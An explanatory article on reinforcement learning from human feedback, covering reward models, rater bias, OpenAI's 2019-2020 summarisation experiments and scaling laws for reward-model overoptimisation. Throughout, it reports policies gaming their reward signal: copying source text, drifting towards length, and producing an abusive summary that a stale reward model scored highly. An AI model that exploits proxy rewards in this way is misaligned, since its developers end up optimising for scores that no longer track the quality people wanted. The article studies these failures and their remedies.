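# Human raters, reward models and the drift of preference signals towards easy proxies

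## How training on human preferences works, and four things called drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for quality but most readers can say which of two examples they prefer, as with explanations or poems. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) helped make the method standard for chat models, and developers still use versions of it.

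The weak point of training on human preferences is that it uses people's judgements as a proxy for quality. If the judges tend to pick longer answers, or answers that agree with them, training can make a model more long-winded or more agreeable without making it better. Developers also repeat the process, sending the newly trained model's answers back to the judges, so the model and its judges may change one another. People call all of this "drift", but the word covers at least four mechanisms, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

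### One round, from prompt to policy update

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text on the web. Developers first fine-tune it on example exchanges so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. The InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 examples, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The fine-tuned model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer.

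In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, for example, Lambert asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhyming couplets, and its fish resolves to find new joys every day. The other is looser and based on the old joke about a three-second memory, which makes each lap of the bowl feel new. In a training round, the policy would normally write both poems itself by answering the same prompt twice.

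Suppose a rater now reads the two poems and picks the couplets. Raters are people who judge answers for training, whether paid labellers or users pressing a feedback button. The prompt, the two poems and the choice together make one preference comparison. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but developers usually reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before training on it. As Lambert points out in the textbook's chapter on preference data, both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one is only better than the other.

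Next comes the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers fit it to thousands of comparisons with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the score difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two gives 88. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Fitting to our rater's choice raises the couplets' score a little relative to the other poem's. The formula uses only score differences,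 so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities.

In the last step, the policy generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each score applies to the whole answer, so if a poem scores well because of its last line, training also makes its title and punctuation more likely. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this step.

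Left alone, the algorithm would push the policy towards any text that happens to score well, however odd. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the probabilities it assigns to all possible answers to $x$. The first term is the average score ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for expected value) when prompts come from the collection $D$ and answers from the policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy as it was before this step. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two policies differ. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$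 over prompts and the new policy's answers, in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities. At one nat, the new policy's answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the new policy as under the old. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a small one lets it change more to increase its reward.

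This objective has an exact solution, which is useful later on:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Under the best policy $\pi^{*}$, the probability of each answer is its old probability times an exponential of its score. $Z(x)$ only rescales these probabilities so they sum to one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses that solution to avoid needing a separate reward model. Rearranging the equation gives each score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, plus a constant that cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Developers can then put those probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Best-of-n instead keeps the reward model and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers, and the system selects the one with the highest score to show to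 a user or use as training material.

Iterated RLHF repeats this cycle. Raters compare answers from the newest policy, and developers retrain the reward model and then the policy. Lambert cites early versions of Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as examples, and says that by 2026 the leading chat models go through many rounds of training.

### What makes a proxy easy

A reward model has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, using a limited number of comparisons. It picks up proxies, measurable features that stand in for the quality wanted. The rater who compared the goldfish poems may have preferred one for the fish's character, for its rhymes, or simply because it came first on the screen. One comparison cannot separate these reasons, and a few thousand will do so only if enough pairs differ in only one of these respects.

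A proxy can be easy in two senses. It is easy to fit when a reward model can learn it from few comparisons, because the feature is superficial and appears in all kinds of answers, as length and cheerful opening sentences do. It is easy to produce when the policy can increase it with little change, as measured by KL divergence. The two do not always go together. Correcting a wrong date changes only a few characters, but a reward model cannot learn which dates are right from a small set of comparisons. A weak policy may be unable to keep up a rhyme scheme for forty lines, even if the reward model readily detects one.

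Trouble is most likely when both conditions hold, because the reward model learns the feature before anything subtler and the policy can earn the reward without getting better at the task. The feature can still have value, since many people do like rhyme. It becomes a problem when more of the feature no longer indicates more of the quality it stands for.

### Four mechanisms under one name

The first mechanism is amplification, in which training turns a small, constant rater bias into a large change in the policy. Suppose raters prefer a rhymed poem to an equally good unrhymed one 55 per cent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score advantage of 0.2. Suppose also that the policy starts out rhyming half its poems and that developers set $\beta$ at 0.05. The exact solution multiplies the odds of rhyme by $e^{0.2/0.05}$, or about 55, so the policy ends up rhyming 98 per cent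 of the time, even though raters preferred the unrhymed poem in 45 per cent of comparisons. No rater has changed their mind, and the reward model has measured their preferences correctly. The figure is only an illustration, because real training rarely reaches the exact optimum and other features also affect the result. Lambert lists several biases that can pass from raters into models this way, including prefix bias, where the opening of an answer influences the choice too much.

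A stale reward model is a different fault, in which the scores stop matching what raters think. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons of one policy's answers. Training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score kinds of text that no rater ever compared. Some of those scores will be too high, and optimisation pushes the policy towards the answers that receive them. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The usual remedy is to collect comparisons "on-policy", from the current model or its close relatives. Lambert treats this as an important working assumption of the field but admits that the evidence for it is thinly documented.

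That remedy introduces the third mechanism, shifting comparisons, in which the policy's own answers determine which pairs the raters see. Once nearly every goldfish poem rhymes, nearly every new pair consists of two rhymed poems, and the raters' choices carry almost no information about whether rhyme is worth having. The choices still reflect finer differences, such as which poem has the more cheerful ending. A reward model retrained only on the new pairs has little data to constrain its score for rhyme, and it gives weight to features that hardly mattered before. Training then pushes the next policy towards those features. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data weakens the effect.

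Finally, the raters' own standards can change. Someone who has read three thousand rhymed poems may come to expect rhyme or grow tired of it. Lambert says that preferences drift "during and after labeling" and depend on context and framing, which breaks the assumptions needed to represent them with a single fixed score. Some of this change comes from the buyer of the data rather than the policy. In his account, a typical contract for about $500,000 of human comparisons may run for six weeks, and the buyer and vendor spend the first week narrowing the goals and method. Raters' standards are supposed to change during that week in response to the buyer's corrections.

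Only shifting comparisons and changing raters can produce co-adaptation, in which the policy alters what raters or reward models learn from and their altered signal then alters the policy. Under amplification, raters influence the policy but it does not influence them, and the raters' bias stays the same size. A stale reward model is frozen, so the policy's answers cannot change it. With shifting comparisons, the policy changes the data the reward model learns from, and with changing raters, it changes how people judge, provided that its answers caused the change. This feedback may also help. If raters see the policy's newest bad habit and mark it down, the next reward model penalises it, which is the main reason for running further rounds.

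A rising reward score can't be used to tell which of these four is happening, because training maximises the score, and it rises in all four cases as well as when the answers really improve. Comparing scores across rounds is even less informative, because a retrained reward model can have a different zero point and scale.

Developers can tell these mechanisms apart by holding one part of the process fixed while they measure. If raters dislike new answers that the reward model scores highly, the reward model is stale. If they like those answers, developers can mix some first-round pairs into the rating queue. If choices on the repeated pairs differ from the original ones by more than raters' ordinary inconsistency, the raters' judgments have changed. If the raters are steady but reward models fitted to early and late pairs disagree about the same answers, the choice of pairs is the likely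 cause. If the raters are steady, the reward model predicts their choices well and the trait has still grown, the remaining explanation is amplification. Fresh comparisons from the same raters will not fix amplification, because they bring the same bias to every new pair.

### Where human comparisons still enter in 2026

Human raters are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, developers rely heavily on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. For many other tasks, a language model acts as a simulated rater, often with a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Cost explains much of the shift. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that a comparison costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. In his 2026 account, synthetic text has largely replaced human-written text in fine-tuning,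 but the evidence on preference data is mixed. Academic studies find that model judgements perform comparably, yet the leading laboratories still use human preference data and treat it as an advantage that is hard for competitors to copy. The exact balance in the newest models is not public.

He also passes on a rule of thumb that human comparisons are noisy but low in bias, while model judgements are low in noise but biased. If that is right, replacing raters with a fixed judge model removes one kind of drift, because a frozen judge cannot grow used to the policy's style. But it increases another kind, because the judge's biases are consistent from one comparison to the next, and training amplifies consistent biases.

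*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes an RLHF stage that uses two sources of human preferences, the human-annotated comparisons in HelpSteer3 and visitors' votes on the public comparison site Arena. The stage also uses a synthetic safety dataset. Its reward model is generative and writes out its reasoning about the strengths of both answers before scoring them. Both human datasets predate the model being trained, so its answers cannot have influenced them. This rules out co-adaptation through this data, so staleness is the greater risk.

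NVIDIA's larger model of the same year ran into that risk. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller than the policy, and that reasoning reward models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. NVIDIA responded by building a new reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself and running several rounds of RLHF. After each round, engineers looked for weaknesses on internal chat tests and assembled data to address them. The reward model accepts written principles, so they could also redirect it between rounds without retraining it. The policy's behavior therefore influenced the reward signal through the engineers' choice of data and principles.

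*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA collected new preference data for the successor models and changed how it compares answers. NVIDIA previously compared the policy's answers with one another. It now compares each with a fixed answer from another open model, Google's Gemma 4, and averages the scores across the criteria of a rubric. Because the comparison answer is fixed, the meaning of a score changes less during training, but any bias in the reward model remains.

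Human preferences can also be used one step earlier, when the rubrics are written. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained on human choices between research reports to write criteria for each new question. Its rubrics matched human preferences on about 65 per cent of held-out pairs, while general rubrics written by humans did little better than chance.

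The Chinese developer Zhipu AI also uses people as writers. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a reward system for general chat that combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model. One gives scores that vary little but is easier to exploit through superficial patterns, while the other is harder to exploit but more erratic. The developers add answers by human experts as reference points for style, because they found that optimising on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

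## Summaries that copied the source: OpenAI's experiments of 2019 and 2020

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), published three years before InstructGPT, describes an early case of a language model learning unintended behaviour from its raters. The team trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two concerned style, and the model had to continue a passage from a book either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for each. The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. With 60,000 comparisons per task, the model learned mostly to copy sentences from the source text.

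### Labels collected while the policy trained

For each comparison, a freelancer working through the data-labelling company Scale AI read a post or article with four summaries and picked the best. To keep the reward model up to date, the researchers went on collecting labels during training, in effect running iterated RLHF with very short rounds. They fitted the reward model once before training and 19 times during it, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. Training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Scale typically had to return each judgement within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

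By the end of training, 71 per cent of the sentences in the policy's Reddit summaries were copied straight from the post, and 98 per cent of those in its news summaries were copied from the article. The figures for GPT-2 before this training were about 4 and 8 per cent. The policy's Reddit summaries began with the post's opening words 28 per cent of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 also skipped those openings before this training, so the pattern doesn't show that the reward model rewarded anything beyond copying.

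One post in the published samples is by a fan of the singer Emma Blackery. The fan's own summary, used as the human-written reference, was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The trained policy skipped the post's first paragraph and copied the next four sentences almost word for word. A rater could reasonably prefer that copy to the reference.

The raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written references for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. A baseline called lead-3, which takes the first three sentences of the source, beat the references for 97 per cent of posts and 89 per cent of articles. It also narrowly beat the trained policy.

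### What the raters were checking

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Raters had instructions to mark down information that did not appear in the source, but none to mark down copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 6 from each dataset for GPT-2 without fine-tuning. A version fine-tuned on human-written summaries instead managed 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. The raters were therefore rewarding accuracy, which is valuable in a summary.

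Raters may have preferred copied text because they were in a hurry, since it takes less time to see whether a sentence appears in the source than to judge whether a summary captures the point. Accuracy does not explain why they preferred it to the human references, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI described the raters' presumed rule as "if the summary copies, then select it". The researchers inferred this rule from the raters' choices, and the paper's abstract says only that the models "may be exploiting" such heuristics.

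Quality control was unlikely to catch this. Scale mixed test questions with agreed answers into the real ones, but took them from GPT-2's original output, where copied sentences were rare. Passing was therefore little evidence of how a rater would choose once copied summaries were common. The researchers' own later check also used only the original output, and even there raters and researchers often disagreed. On Reddit posts, a researcher and a rater picked the same summary out of four either 46 or 38 per cent of the time (the paper's text and table give different figures), compared with about 60 per cent for two researchers and 25 per cent for guessing.

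### Training the raters as well as the model

The raters had judged the 2019 summaries good, but the researchers found them fairly poor. More labels of the same kind would only have trained the reward model to match the raters' preferences more closely, so for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed how the raters worked.

OpenAI's researchers stopped collecting labels during training. They sent raters large batches of summary pairs, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and then sent another batch, which left time to check the raters' work. According to OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they also hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. Hourly pay removed one incentive to hurry.

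The appendices to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describe the raters' training. The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions, which listed "essence" first among the criteria and accuracy third. New raters did a paid trial, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, a rater had to write down, without seeing the original post, what each seemed to mean. This made it harder to start by looking for copied sentences.

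Between 10 and 20 per cent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters with one another and show them where they differed. Raters could also ask questions in a chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. The 2019 team had no such channel when a coding error reversed the reward in one of its runs. Because raters marked down sexually explicit text, the reversed reward soon trained the policy to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested giving every rater a way to stop the run.

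On pairs of summaries written by a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human summaries, the new raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time (±4 points). By that measure, a rater predicted a researcher's choice as well as another researcher did. The 77 per cent figure isn't comparable with the 2019 figure, because these raters chose between two summaries and guessing would give 50 per cent.

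Agreement also depended on which summaries were being compared. It ranged from about 85 per cent for the best raters on the easiest comparisons to about 65 per cent for the weakest raters on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same RLHF-trained policy. Two raters agreed 71 per cent of the time on summaries from the larger fine-tuned model, but only 60 per cent (plus or minus 6) after RLHF. Later rounds of training need many pairs of this kind, on which raters are least consistent.

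The team also checked whether the raters' standards drifted. Most batches included pairs that compared a summary from the fine-tuned model with the human reference, and a change in standards should have changed how often raters preferred one to the other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that this rate stayed roughly constant, within noise, but gives no figures over time. The evidence is useful but covers only text written without RLHF, so raters could have changed their minds about some habit of the newer policies without affecting the rate. The researchers' regular feedback was also meant to keep standards steady in any case.

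### When the raters rejected what the reward model liked

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the model stopped being useful. They trained several policies against a frozen, earlier version of the reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

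The most heavily optimised policy finished about 250 nats from its starting point, against 14 to 18 for the project's final models. One sample in OpenAI's post summarises a man's question about taking up gymnastics at 28. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and soon turns abusive. The style got its high scores from an out-of-date reward model, and no rater had asked for it. In 2019, by contrast, the raters liked what the policy had learned to write.

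A reward model can learn a proxy of its own even when the raters are careful. The team took summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end, although these posts don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three, while the larger one scored the unaltered summary higher about three times in four. The smaller model probably favored the added question because around two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and many of those ended in a plea for help.

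### Which kind of drift was it?

The copying in 2019 looks most like amplification. The instructions and the demand for quick answers were in place from the start, and raters already disagreed with researchers about the original model's output. Even a weak preference for copying would have been enough. The team scaled rewards to a standard deviation of one and set $\beta$ at 0.03 for Reddit posts. If every summary is either copied or not, then under the exact solution given earlier, a reward advantage of about an eighth of a standard deviation raises the copied share from 4 to 71 per cent. This calculation is rough, and the 97 per cent vote for lead-3 suggests the raters' real preference was much stronger.

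Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed may have encouraged copying. Ziegler and colleagues trained another policy on 60,000 labels for the original model's output only. Raters preferred the continuously updated policy on 64 per cent of Reddit posts, and the researchers found that the other policy often made false statements. Whole copied sentences are usually true, so the other policy probably copied less. If so, the new comparisons did encourage copying, but they could have done so simply by fitting the reward model more closely to a preference the raters already had.

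In an earlier version of the experiment, raters scored summaries from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the changing policy's output. So the policy did affect the raters themselves, but it may not have changed which summary they would choose, because a person can become stricter and still rank everything the same way. The study reports no test with repeated pairs, which would have helped to settle this.

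It is tempting to read 2020 as proof that training the raters cured the problem. Copying did stay in check. When *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measured the share of word pairs taken in order from the post, the larger policy scored 46 per cent after RLHF and 49 per cent before it. But too much else had changed:

| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
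| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point of the main policies | GPT-2, not fine-tuned on summaries | Models fine-tuned on human-written summaries |
| Labels | Collected during training | Collected in batches |
| Raters | Freelancers managed by Scale AI | Contractors trained by the researchers |
| Choice | Best of four | Better of two, with a confidence rating |
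| Maximum length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 75 | 48 |

The starting point alone could explain much of the difference. In 2019 the team also used the old labelling system to run RLHF on a version of GPT-2 that it had first fine-tuned on human-written summaries. That policy copied 6 per cent of its sentences on Reddit and 30 per cent on news. The reason is unclear, since fine-tuned GPT-2 did not copy much less than ordinary GPT-2 before RLHF. The raters still preferred the policy that copied heavily, by 80 to 20 on Reddit and 74 to 26 on news. A policy can therefore copy little even when its raters like copying, so the low figure in 2020 is weak evidence of whether training had changed the raters' taste.

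The later work also suggests that the 2019 raters were less careless than they seemed, at least on news. Trained raters still gave lead-3 a higher average score than the human references, 6.23 against 5.54 out of 7. The researchers reviewed 143 of these judgements, looked closely at the 20 in which lead-3 won by the widest margins, and agreed with the raters. Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key point and ten contained information missing from the article, probably because the news sites had written them as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. On Reddit, simple copying now did badly, but the team had removed very short and very long references from the data, so copied text was no longer compared with summaries like "Emma music gud".

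Copying was a reasonable sign of quality. On summaries from the smaller fine-tuned model, a rule that always picks the summary with more copied text matched the raters' choice 58 per cent of the time and the researchers' choice 62 per cent of the time, with a margin of 4 points on the second figure. To show how much the raters' training achieved, an experiment would have to change only that training and keep the models and data the same.

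Length remained an easy proxy for quality even with the better-trained raters. On the same summaries, a rule that always picks the longer one agreed with raters 54 per cent of the time and with researchers 55 per cent of the time (plus or minus 4 points). That is close to the small bias in the goldfish example, and the policies converged on the longest summaries the task allowed. Adjusting for length cut raters' preference for the larger policy over the human references from 70 to 65 per cent, so most of the improvement was not due to length. Checking raters against researchers could hardly have exposed this bias, because the researchers' choices also leaned towards longer summaries.

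## Optimising against a fixed reward model

In 2020, an OpenAI policy optimised too hard against a frozen reward model produced an abusive summary about gymnastics. Measuring in detail how quality declines under such optimisation takes a great many human comparisons, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a model. The models it used are now old, but later studies still borrow its design. The design shows what happens when neither the raters nor the reward model can change.

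### A model in place of the raters

The stand-in was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The team called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as true quality. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the team marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation did not use.

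Both scores rose at first. With more optimisation the proxy score went on rising and the gold score fell. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing among ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. From a hundred answers it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score was 0.90 and the gold score −0.34. Single prompts are erratic (from 30,000 answers the same proxy picked a passable one about potholes), so the team averaged over many prompts and fitted a curve for each method:

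$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight that shares its symbol. Roughly, each $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises, and the matching $\beta$ sets how fast errors reduce the gain.

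For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where n is the number of answers. The team chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The second formula is less well supported. The team chose it because it fitted better than the alternatives, and it can't hold near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

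### Where the curves peak

Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives the distance $d^*$ at which true quality is highest, and the gain at that point:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \quad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}; \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}, \quad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta_{\text{RL}}\, e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$$

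The best-of-n score peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, which one caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score itself. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at $e$ times its own peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at that peak.

KL divergence is a poor yardstick for comparing the two methods, though. Reinforcement learning needs far more of it for the same improvement, partly because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

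Policies could be optimised further against larger proxies before quality dropped. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell steadily as they grew. The distance at which quality peaks depends exponentially on $\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}$, so a modest fall in $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ moves the peak a long way. If the ratio rises from 3 to 4, the policy can go 2.7 times as far before quality drops.

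More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely changed the proxies' error on held-out pairs, while training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly reduced it. A larger policy made little difference to overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

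The team ran most of the reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result may depend on their training settings.

Why does quality fall, and not just level off? Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the apparent gain:

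$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind shrinks the gain but cannot produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This is the problem of the stale reward model described earlier, and the usual remedy is to retrain on new comparisons.

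### What later studies found

The same rise and fall appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports on DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 to judge how often a policy's answers beat those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the rise and fall is better established than that curve's logarithmic term.

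Gao and colleagues found no neat law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt in hand. The idea behind the second term is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and a policy that learns from them can at best pick the best relevant one. The best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly. With $p$ at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37 per cent. The formula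 also suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 per cent. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the square root. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

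The decline can be avoided, at least over the range tested so far by one team. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model design with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons in some runs. They trained five proxies on the same data from different random starting points, then scored each answer either by the lowest of its five scores or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, the gold score never began to fall under either rule, up to n = 12,500. Optimising against the plain average still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

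Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single proxy needed 0.2 and ended up with a clearly worse policy. Ensembles work because five models tend to make different mistakes where data is thin, so all five rarely overrate the same answer. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of this work in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ensembles don't protect against mistakes all five models share. Rater bias is one such mistake, because it affects the labels on which every model trains.

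Averages can also hide failures on particular prompts. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) followed individual prompts between checkpoints of small, GPT-2-scale policies and counted how often the reward rose while a Claude judge's score fell. This happened in 14.5 per cent of cases with no KL penalty and 0.8 per cent with a KL weight of 0.005 or 0.01. The low figure is little evidence of safety, since neither score moved in most of the cases with the penalty. The high figure is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Among the cases where both scores moved, the reward rose and the judge's score fell in 37, but the reverse happened in 30, and a noisy judge alone would produce many of both.

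Other recent work tries to find faulty scores during training. Many algorithms update a policy by making an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. Ono and colleagues argue that the damage comes mostly from answers that the reward model puts on the wrong side of that average. Their method gives less weight to answers that would switch sides after a small change to the reward model, and they report less reward hacking and better win rates in most of their tests. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks for unusual answers instead. In the internal representation of a specially trained reward model, the answers that GPT-4 flagged as hacked lay far from those of the policy before RLHF. This fits the view that the worst errors occur on unfamiliar text, although the finding relies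 on GPT-4 to recognise hacked answers.

### Which traits spread when the reward model is right

All these remedies address errors in the reward model. Amplification can occur even without such errors, and the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows which traits will become more common.

Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, and let $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. The exact solution weights each answer by $e^{\lambda r}$, so for a given prompt the trait's frequency is

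$$p(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[f\, e^{\lambda r}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda r}\big]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the reference policy's answers. Differentiating the fraction gives

$$\frac{dp}{d\lambda} = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[f r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \operatorname{Cov}_\lambda(f, r)$$

with averages now over the optimised policy's answers. To first order, then, the trait's frequency changes by $\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f,r)/\beta$. A trait spreads if answers that have it tend to score well, and it recedes if they tend to score badly.

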